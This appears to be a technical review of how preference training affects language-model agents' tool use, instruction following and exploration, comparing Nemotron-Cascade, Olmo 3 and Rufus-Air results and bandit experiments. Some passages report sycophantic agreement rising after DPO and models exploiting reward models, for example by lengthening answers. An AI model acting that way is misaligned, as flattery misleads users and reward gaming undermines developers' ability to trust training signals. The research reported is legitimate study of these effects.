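A difference of more than two standard errors occurs by chance only about one time in 20. The table assumes that the checkpoints disagree on 20% of tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 (subset) | Answers questions about scientific papers | 75 | 10.3 points |
| Seal-0 | Searches the web where results conflict | 111 | 8.5 points |
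| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solves programming-contest problems | 454 | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs real software | 500 | 4.0 points |
| BrowseComp | Searches for hard-to-find facts | 1,266 | 2.5 points |

Averaging several attempts per task reduces the part of this error that comes from randomness in the attempts, but not the part that comes from having few tasks.

Developers also choose which checkpoints to keep, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true one. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, kept the best-scoring checkpoint for each response-length setting, and then chose among those partly by reading the outputs. The resulting bias could account for much of a one-point gain but matters little for a ten-point gain.

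### Nemotron-Cascade: RLHF as the first step after SFT

Wang and colleagues applied RLHF directly after SFT to three Nemotron-Cascade models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. One 8B model, called "unified", can answer with or without written reasoning, while the other two models always reason first. The table gives scores before and after RLHF.

| Benchmark | 8B unified | 8B reasoning | 14B reasoning |
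|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 → 90.1 | 71.7 → 89.9 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| IFEval | 70.8 → 50.1 | 66.3 → 45.5 | 69.8 → 56.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 → 24.5 | 23.2 → 23.9 | 24.3 → 25.6 |

ArenaHard uses an AI judge to compare answers to difficult chat prompts, so a gain there is expected from preference training. LiveCodeBench scores also rose by 9 to 11 points, well outside the range of chance in all three models. This gain is more surprising because the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics or code.

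The software results cover every later stage as well. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, averaged over four attempts:

| After this stage | 8B unified | 8B reasoning | 14B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.1 | 30.2 | 34.5 |
| RLHF | 28.2 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Instruction-following RL | 28.3 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics RL | 30.6 | 32.5 | 39.7 |
| Code RL | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
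| Software-engineering RL | 37.2 | 38.5 | 43.1 |

RLHF added between 2.1 and 4.3 points. The instruction-following stage had little to do with software repair and moved each model's score by less than one point, which gives a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, the gains of the two reasoning models are probably real. The unified model's gain is less certain, since mathematics training moved its score by a similar amount. In the 14B model, RLHF accounted for half of the improvement after SFT and added more than the stage that trained directly on software repair.

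Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less verbosity and repetition. Their setup also favors shorter reasoning for a reason largely unrelated to human preferences. During RLHF, they limited each response to 12,000 tokens, and the reward model normally scored only the final answer, not the reasoning. If a response reached the limit before the reasoning was finished, the reward model scored the unfinished text instead. It usually gave this text a low score, even if the reasoning was on the right track, because its training data contained no such text.

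Wang and colleagues found that small and medium-sized SFT checkpoints failed to finish 15% to 20% of their answers to AIME problems within 32,000 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF made the unified model's reasoning much shorter while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. This supports the argument that a model benefits from rambling less, but it is weaker evidence that digressions accumulate over an agent's steps, because the model solved each problem in a single response.

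The SWE-bench figures have a similar limit, because the fixed Agentless workflow leaves the model no choice about what to do next. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of one such gain carries over to OpenHands, where the model chooses its own actions. After a later model was trained on code repair within the fixed workflow, its score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in that workflow and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands. If the gains from RLHF carried over at the same rate, they would add about one to two points to an agent's score. That is a rough guess, because the training was different and the one-point change in OpenHands could be chance.

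### What happened to instruction following

IFEval gives a model about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. The Nemotron-Cascade models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points on it during RLHF, far more than chance could explain. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. The RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, so training changed how the models answered such requests. The reward model also favored qualities that people like in an answer, which can conflict with a literal constraint. For example, a reader may prefer a full explanation to one that stops at 100 words, even if the full one breaks the word limit and fails the program's check.

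Despite this loss, scores rose slightly on IFBench, which tests 58 less common constraints. The next stage rewarded models for passing automatic checks of whether they had followed instructions, which raised IFEval scores to between 81 and 90, well above their level after SFT.

An agent has to obey literal constraints in its tool calls and in any rules its operator sets, so this temporary loss could matter a lot to a developer who stopped after RLHF. Wang and colleagues report tool-calling scores only for the finished models, which scored 64.4 (8B unified) and 67.5 (14B) on BFCL. Qwen's chat versions of the same base models scored 68.1 and 70.4. The two sets of models went through different post-training pipelines, so comparing their scores can't show whether RLHF hurt tool calling.

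### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues report tool-use scores for Olmo 3 Instruct after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. The larger model is a slightly later version called Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT → DPO → final | 32B: SFT → DPO → final |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 48.9 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 57.0 → 58.6 → 58.8 |
| LitQA2 | 38.0 → 43.3 → 38.2 | 47.6 → 53.3 → 55.6 |
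| SimpleQA | 74.2 → 79.8 → 79.3 | 82.3 → 85.3 → 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

LitQA2 and SimpleQA both used an actual agent loop. For LitQA2, the agent had eight functions for looking up scientific papers. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it could search the web and open pages. It had at most ten turns to answer. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the results.

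The LitQA2 gains amount to only about four questions out of 75. The 7B model gained four questions after DPO and lost about as many in the next stage, which is consistent with noise. The SimpleQA gains of 5.6 and 3.0 points are more convincing because both models kept nearly all of the improvement through the final stage. These gains also reflect tool use rather than memorized facts, since the finished 7B model answered only 3.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without tools.

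On BFCL, DPO raised the models' scores by only 0.7 and 1.6 points. One explanation is that the models had already learned the format of a tool call during SFT, as expected from the argument about instruction following and format. But the 32B model still failed more than 40% of the time, so DPO did little to reduce the errors that remained after SFT.

That is less surprising given what the preference pairs contained. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two main sets of 125,000 pairs each. One set contrasts replies from a strong model with those from a weak one, and the other uses replies judged by a GPT model. Ettinger and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations in which only the last turn differed between the preferred and the rejected version. Human votes played no direct part. No pair contrasted a better tool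 call with a worse one, so any improvement in tool use must have carried over from other kinds of text.

How much DPO helps also depends on how different the two replies in each pair are. When Ettinger and colleagues switched to a newer judge and stronger models for writing replies, their model averaged 55.4 on nine chat and reasoning benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 with older data. They suspect that the new replies were all too good to provide a useful contrast. Including weaker models and always rejecting the worst reply raised the average to 57.4, and adding the strong-versus-weak pairs raised it to 60.4. Preference training could therefore have almost no effect when the pairs are poorly contrasted.

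The same experiments show the rise and fall expected from over-optimization. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or did not help. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall, so the best stopping point depends on the task. A developer who stops training when chat scores peak may stop too early or too late for an agent.

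Tool-use scores can also rise while a model gets worse in other ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage. Training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. LitQA2 and SimpleQA would not detect this because their questions don't include a user who insists on a wrong answer.

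### Rufus-Air: RLHF after the agent stages

Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages. They started with SFT, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, followed by three agent stages for general tool use, coding and web search. The last stage, RLHF, used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters and ran for only 29 iterations.

This order makes the pipeline a useful test of whether preference training damages an agent that already works. The table compares the last score before RLHF with the score of the finished model.

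| Benchmark | Before RLHF | Finished model | Training in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 37.2 | 37.1 | RLHF |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions, with search) | 51.1 | 51.1 | RLHF |
| Seal-0 | 54.0 | 51.4 | RLHF |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 65.6 | Search, RLHF |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 40.2 | 42.7 | Search, RLHF |
| MCP-Atlas (multi-step tool use) | 42.8 | 45.3 | Coding, search, RLHF |

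None of these changes is clear evidence of an effect. The model answered three fewer questions correctly on Seal-0 and completed about two more of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. It solved 11 fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified, a drop of about one standard error. Chang and colleagues also warn against attributing a change across several stages to just one of them, because they did not run the same benchmarks after every stage. The SWE-bench Verified score, for example, could have fallen during the search training.

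RLHF did raise the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of ArenaHard, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Instruction following did not decline as it had in Nemotron-Cascade, and the IFBench score went from 80.0 to 80.7.

BrowseComp is the most informative of the agent results because it has the most questions and the longest tasks, with about 100 tool calls per question. If all 100 calls had to succeed, a score of 37.2% would imply that each call succeeds 99.0% of the time. Lowering that per-call rate by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the score to 33.6%, a drop large enough to detect with 1,266 questions. The actual score fell by only 0.1 points. An agent can recover from a bad search, so the test is less sensitive than this calculation implies. Still, any harm to individual steps must have been very small or easy to recover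 from.

This result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless to agents in general, because the run was short and its prompts were nothing like web searches. The prompts came from a dataset whose preferred replies average 79 tokens, while successful search trajectories run to tens of thousands.

### Why reward models struggle with agent prompts

Chang and colleagues left agent prompts out of RLHF because they found that the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response satisfied complex constraints. Instruction-following prompts were unsuitable for the same reason. A response can read well while violating one of several conditions. Agent responses are even harder to check, since the reward model would have to compare them with what the tools returned.

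They had similar trouble with ordinary prompts. Their first runs used HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They then removed examples with missing, empty or degenerate responses, which left 75,815 of about 112,000. They also tried HelpSteer3, whose prompts are broader and more complex. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

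The failure with HelpSteer3 was not obvious in advance. On HelpSteer3's recorded pairs, the reward model scored preferred replies an average of 6.7 points higher than rejected ones, compared with 4.2 points on HH-RLHF. A reward model can therefore rank a dataset's finished replies well and still give poor guidance on the replies a model writes during training.

Wang and colleagues also found that reward models that scored poorly on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, usually led to poor results, but the highest-scoring one was not always the best to train with. Prompts unlike the reward model's own training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team drew all its RLHF prompts from that data.

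A larger reward model helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model against reward models of different sizes. With the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters), the trained model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest (72 billion), response lengths stayed much more stable and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about three points higher, but scores on code differed by less than one point.

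A long agent trajectory combines several of these difficulties. It differs from the text in most preference datasets, it may contain many constraints, and its quality depends on events that the closing message may not mention. Developers therefore tend to train agents with automatic checks and use RLHF for conversation, so the scores from these three pipelines mostly measure how training on preferences about chat and reasoning carries over to tool use. They don't show what would happen if people or models compared the agent's actions directly.

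### Where the preference stage goes

The pipelines disagree about when to do preference training because their developers worry about different things.

| Pipeline | Position of preference training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | First, directly after SFT | Shorter, cleaner reasoning helps later stages |
| Olmo 3 | DPO after SFT, before reinforcement learning | A better starting point for reinforcement learning |
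| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Middle | Repairs chat quality after strict instruction training |
| Nemotron 3 Super | During the main reinforcement learning and again near the end | Improves behavior and interaction quality |
| Rufus-Air | Last | Limits the time in which the model can exploit the reward |

Wang and colleagues first tried training on mathematics and code before RLHF. They reversed the order because a model that had already gone through RLHF started with better mathematical reasoning and needed fewer steps to improve further. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit. They point out that this order does not protect what the model learned earlier, since the last stage changes the same parameters as the earlier stages. They also don't claim to have found the best order, as they tested only a few alternatives.

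Only Olmo 3 comes with an experiment that adds and removes the preference stage while keeping the rest of the training largely the same. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B reasoning model and ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with and without DPO beforehand. These are single runs:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
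| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points without later reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points with it, so the later training did not make the preference stage redundant. DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score, but reinforcement learning that rewarded following instructions recovered almost all of the loss. None of the ten benchmarks involves an agent, but as with Nemotron-Cascade, code improved and literal instruction following got worse until a later stage repaired it.

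For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between preferred and rejected replies in the chat and multi-turn data to 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered some of its scores after DPO, especially in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise version scored higher. They suspect that shorter answers make better use of the limited space that reinforcement learning allows. A score taken right after the preference stage can therefore underestimate how much that stage helps the finished model.

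Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for passing automatic checks made its answers worse by human standards. If a check tests only whether a summary has fewer than 300 words, a bad summary can earn full marks. For the models that always reason, they combined the checks with scores from a reward model. A response that broke an instruction received a reward of zero. One that followed all instructions received 1 plus a number between 0 and 1, based on how its reward-model score compared with others in its group. ArenaHard scores still fell by about three points, a small loss compared with the gains of 25 to 38 points on IFEval.

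In Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues reversed the order and trained instruction following before RLHF. They had found that instruction-following training hurts chat quality, while their version of RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. This RLHF stage ran for about 30 steps with a KL penalty, compared with about 800 steps and no penalty in the first Nemotron-Cascade. It also used a much larger reward model, which reasons about two replies before comparing them. Rufus-Air, with 29 iterations, avoided the loss as well. Longer RLHF without a penalty is thus a plausible explanation for the damage in the first pipeline, though no experiment has isolated it from the other changes.

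### Recovering lost scores by distillation

Changing the order did not remove all interference, so Yang and colleagues added a step called multi-domain on-policy distillation before RLHF. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns. They used three teachers from their own pipeline: the SFT checkpoint for mathematics, a checkpoint trained with RLHF for chat, and a checkpoint from the end of the instruction-following and multi-domain stages for the remaining skills.

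The student writes a response to each prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt evaluates every token. For a token $y_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$, the training signal is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Training raises a token's probability if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. The signal approaches zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. It also provides more information than an ordinary reward, which gives every token in a response the same credit or blame.

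From the same starting point, 52 steps of distillation raised the Arena-Hard score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 80.7. On creative writing, the two methods ended up nearly equal, at 71.0 and 71.2. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation brought the AIME 2025 score back to the teacher's level within 30 steps.

This makes the order of stages less important for a developer, who can use an earlier checkpoint to restore a skill that a later stage damaged. It also makes the effect of preference training harder to measure. The RLHF teacher had already influenced the student before the RLHF stage began, so scores from just before and just after that stage would not show the full effect. A similar problem arises with *Nemotron 3 Super*, because Nvidia used a reward model trained on human preferences throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage, alongside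 21 training environments that included tool use. It then ran a separate RLHF stage. Isolating the effect of preferences on such an agent would require training it again without them.

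## Does preference training make agents explore less?

A model can score higher on average while trying fewer approaches. This matters when an agent has to search, because its first approach may be wrong. Preference training usually makes a model's outputs more alike, and it makes models easier to beat in games that reward unpredictability. There is less evidence on whether it also makes agents explore less. The most detailed experiments on exploration did not compare models before and after preference training. Training on task success can also narrow behavior.

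### Entropy and exploration

Entropy measures how widely an agent's probability is spread over its options. For actions $a$ in state $s$, it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If four actions each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one action has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options: 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

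Exploration means choosing an action to learn about it, even though another action currently looks better. Entropy helps because an agent that acts at random eventually tries everything, but an agent can have either one without the other. An agent that opens ten log files in alphabetical order has zero entropy and still explores all ten. Another agent might word its reasoning in a hundred ways and always run the same command, so its text has high entropy but it explores nothing.

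### What settling early costs

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs and a limited number of pulls. Suppose ten machines pay 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points per pull, in an order the agent doesn't know. If the agent tries $k$ machines once each and then stays with the best one it has found, that machine pays $11k/(k+1)$ points per pull on average.

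| Machines tried | Average total after 10 pulls | Average total after 50 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 275 |
| 4 | 75 | 427 |
| 10 | 55 | 455 |

An agent that stops exploring after four machines has a 60% chance of never having tried the best one. Stopping there is sensible with 10 pulls, but with 50 pulls the agent scores 28 points less than if it had tried every machine. Its cumulative regret, the shortfall from always playing the best machine, is 73 points out of 500.

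Random payoffs make early commitment riskier. Suppose one machine pays out half the time and another 70% of the time. An agent that pulls each once and commits to the better result, flipping a coin if they tie, ends up with the worse machine 40% of the time. Pulling each machine five times before committing lowers the risk to 26%.

A well-known solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest value of

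$$\bar{r}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N(a)$ is how many times the agent has pulled it by step $t$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried arms. The algorithm explores without randomness.

### Why preferences concentrate probability

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, which can make a slightly preferred reply much more likely than the others. Suppose an agent has four equally likely search strategies, each chosen 25% of the time, and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer the first strategy to the second only 52.5% of the time, and to the last only 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy still chooses the first strategy 86% of the time.

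The effective number of strategies falls from 4 to 1.6. If the agent fails and starts again from scratch, the chance that it repeats its first strategy rises from 25% to 76%. This does no harm if the first strategy works whenever any of the others would, but it is harmful if different problems need different strategies and the raters only mildly preferred one style.

### How much variety each stage removes

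In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this narrowing in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF (beta = 0.05). For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although the two models did not differ meaningfully on a test for contradictions between summaries.

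GPT-4 still rated the RLHF model's summaries as better, including summaries of news articles, which were unlike the model's training data. In a separate instruction-following experiment, RLHF generalized much better than SFT to unfamiliar requests that contained several steps. Those requests resemble an agent's work more than summarization does, but Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in how varied the instruction-following models' outputs were. They suspect that their measures of variety work poorly on longer outputs.

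When Kirk and colleagues raised beta, the weight on the KL penalty, quality fell as expected, but variety fell too. According to the formula, a larger beta should have preserved variety by keeping the model closer to the SFT model. Developers therefore can't count on a stronger KL penalty to restore variety.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures how each post-training stage of Olmo 3 7B changes the variety of the model's answers. It compares the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

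| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full pipelines, imitation (SFT) removed more variety than preference training (DPO) did. The Think model's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, so little variety remained for DPO to remove. The Instruct model learned from more sources, and DPO then lowered its variety by 23 points.

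Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which an agent is better off without. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, only 38% of the loss remained when only correct answers were compared. On IFEval, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among correct answers.

Turning off the Think model's written reasoning doesn't restore variety. Its answers stayed just as similar to one another on nearly every task, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tests with checkable answers.

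### Games that punish predictability

Variety between summaries is only indirectly related to decisions. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested tasks in which being predictable causes losses. They used the Llama 3.1 base model at 8 and 70 billion parameters, three successive stages of Tülu 3 built on it, and Meta's own chat version.

In Rock Paper Scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities. The program always played the move that beats the model's most likely choice, so a model that plays rock 90% of the time loses 90% of its rounds. The best defense is to play each move a third of the time. In Hide and Seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to pick. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus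 the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock Paper Scissors, 8B | Rock Paper Scissors, 70B | Hide and Seek, 8B | Hide and Seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

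These scores are the clearest evidence that preference training adds to the narrowing caused by imitation. DPO lowered the score by 10 to 13 points in Rock Paper Scissors and by 32 to 36 points in Hide and Seek. SFT lowered the score more than DPO did in Hide and Seek, but less in Rock Paper Scissors.

The models given further training after the base stage also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts compare this to people becoming more confident when things go well. An agent with the same habit might stop looking for alternatives after an early success, though the experiment did not test that.

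Models show a similar bias when asked to pick random numbers. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's chat model answered 7 most of the time. The base models also favored 7, but far less strongly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models most often gave ten different ones, whereas truly random sequences most often contain three repeats.

These games are a harsher test than real use, where opponents can't read a model's probabilities and an agent that can run code could call a random-number generator. Some exploration methods, such as UCB, also don't require randomness. The results matter most for agents that rely on their own sampling to vary their behavior, such as several copies of an agent that a developer runs in the hope that they will try different things.

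### Predicting versus acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Predicting vs. Acting* that acting well may require some narrowing. They compared next-token prediction in base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families and in versions trained by RLHF. They measured it by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually follow.

The RLHF models predicted text worse than their base models on all nine collections tested, which included web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models' development, and chat conversations like those used in preference training. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the RLHF models still did worse. The RLHF model also did worse in a separate test that scored only how high the correct next word ranked, so overconfidence alone does not explain its worse predictions.

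The RLHF models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 90% on text they had written themselves, compared with less than 70% for the base models. Their predictions on text written by people were about as uncertain as the base models' predictions.

Li and colleagues then looked for patterns across whole answers. They drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts and lined them up with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The RLHF models' answers shared "anchor spans", which are identical passages of at least 30 characters at the same position in at least a fifth of the answers. For a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the answers followed the same sequence of anchor spans, with varied text in between.

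On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. The base models' answers lacked this structure, even though Li and colleagues had adjusted the sampling so both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases.

They suggest that anchor spans work as an outline. A model that will probably reach certain passages can prepare for them, whereas a model that might continue in any direction can't plan far ahead. Their argument uses the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows:

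$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Suppose two next states are worth 10 and 0 points. An agent that can choose between them gets 10, while one that lands in either at random averages 5. If an agent's own later choices are random, they reduce its control just as a random environment does. Planning therefore favors predictable behavior, while accurate text prediction requires preserving all the uncertainty in the text. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade planning ability against accuracy in predicting text.

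RLHF models did worse in one experiment and seemed to plan more in the other, but these results don't show that every training method must have this effect. The comparisons also include SFT, which could account for part of the difference. None of the tests involved an agent with tools. A fixed outline could either increase or reduce exploration, because it could just as well be "check each possible cause in turn" as "assume the first cause is right".

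### Lower entropy, more problems solved

Giving a model repeated attempts at each task tests more directly whether narrowing reduces the number of problems it can solve. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% with one attempt, but with five attempts model A rises to 97% while model B stays at 50%. If preference training made a model commit to one approach per problem, the trained model's advantage over the original should shrink or reverse as the number of attempts grows.

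Ettinger and colleagues found no such reversal in Olmo 3 Think. After DPO, the model had lower entropy than after SFT, but its pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 was higher, even with 32 attempts. They conclude that DPO expanded the range of problems the model could solve, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but these results make a large loss of useful variety unlikely.

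The preference pairs contrasted a strong model's reasoning with a much weaker model's, which may explain why the lower entropy did no harm. DPO could make bad reasoning less likely while adding better reasoning. Pairs that differ only in tone or style wouldn't offset the lower entropy in this way. Each AIME attempt also starts afresh, so pass@k doesn't measure whether an agent can use what it learned from a failed attempt to choose the next one, as exploration requires.

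### How language-model agents explore

Several experiments have tested this by giving language models bandit problems described in text. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models without direct instructions to explore often committed early to inferior arms.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the causes in more detail with Google's Gemma 2 models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In a typical version of the task, the prompt describes a room with buttons of different colors and lists every button pressed so far with its payoff. The model writes a short line of reasoning and names its next button. The bandits had 5, 10 or 20 arms and lasted 50 steps. The researchers compared the models with UCB and an agent that chose at random.

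The models did much better than random choice but had three weaknesses.

The most widespread problem was greediness, or staying with the best of the few arms tried so far. With ten arms, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Hardly any model tried new arms after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried 45%.

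The second was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history, whatever its payoff. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, while the 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily. Schmied and colleagues think the bias comes from pretraining, where copying earlier text often helps predict what follows.

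The third weakness was that an agent could describe a sensible search in its reasoning and still not carry it out. The researchers asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each arm and act on the result. Its calculation identified the correct arm in 87% of cases. When it did, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried.

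These results can't be attributed to preference training, because Schmied and colleagues did not compare versions of the same model with and without it. They also tested only small and medium-sized models, so the figures may not apply to current frontier agents. With 20 arms, fifty steps are too few for a fair test, because UCB spends much of its time trying each arm. The larger Gemma models had lower regret in that setting.

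### What training on reward repaired

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the bandits' payoffs, with a penalty for invalid answers. Regret fell for both models. On ten-armed bandits, the share of arms that the 2B model tried dropped at first but ended 12 percentage points higher than before training. When the history contained few repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that action at a high rate when there were many repetitions.

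Training on payoffs alone did not make the agent explore thoroughly. Adding one point of reward during training each time the agent tried a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. A simpler method was to make the agent try every arm once at the start. This brought the untrained 27B model close to UCB, so the model could use information well once it had it.

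SFT on 32,000 example runs of UCB also worked, bringing the 2B model's regret to about UCB's own level. Whether SFT reduces exploration therefore depends on what the examples demonstrate. But low regret doesn't prove that a model explores well. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that both SFT and reinforcement learning improved bandit scores, and linked the gains to more sophisticated exploitation of arms that already looked good.

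The tic-tac-toe experiment tested decisions whose effects carry over to later moves. Before training, the 2B model averaged 0.15 points per game against a random opponent, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training raised this to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game (−0.95) to drawing on average (0). It needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to play this well.

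Written reasoning mattered throughout. The trained 2B model without written reasoning did barely better on bandits than the untrained model with it. Doubling the space for reasoning from 256 to 512 tokens per step made the trained 2B model do as well as the trained 9B model.

### Narrowing without preferences

Reinforcement learning on task success can also reduce variety. The final reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct had a small effect on variety on average, but on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it reduced variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes this to the reward for correct answers, which concentrates probability on the most common successful method.

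In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a more damaging form of this in agents. They trained small Qwen models on a bandit, two grid puzzles and a simulated online shop. The rewards came from the tasks rather than from preference comparisons, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers. In the bandit and the puzzles, performance improved at first and later collapsed.

Early in the bandit training, the model reasoned in varied ways about the reward each arm might give. Later it repeated nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap", in which training reinforces a phrase that once came with a reward until it replaces other reasoning. In the online shop, where the model did well from the start, performance did not collapse.

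In one training run on Frozen Lake, a puzzle about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Attempts that all earn the same reward give the algorithm little to compare, so Wang and colleagues trained the agent only on the starting situations where its results varied most. Dropping the least varied half prevented the collapse in Frozen Lake with PPO but helped less with GRPO.

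The models in *RAGEN* had already been through instruction tuning, which may have made them more prone to collapse. But the collapse happened while they were learning from task rewards, so a loss of variety in an agent is not enough to show that preference training caused it.

Varied reasoning does not guarantee varied actions either. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured the entropy of only the tokens that make up the agent's action. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this action entropy was lower when the agent reasoned first, because the agent had often settled on an action while reasoning.

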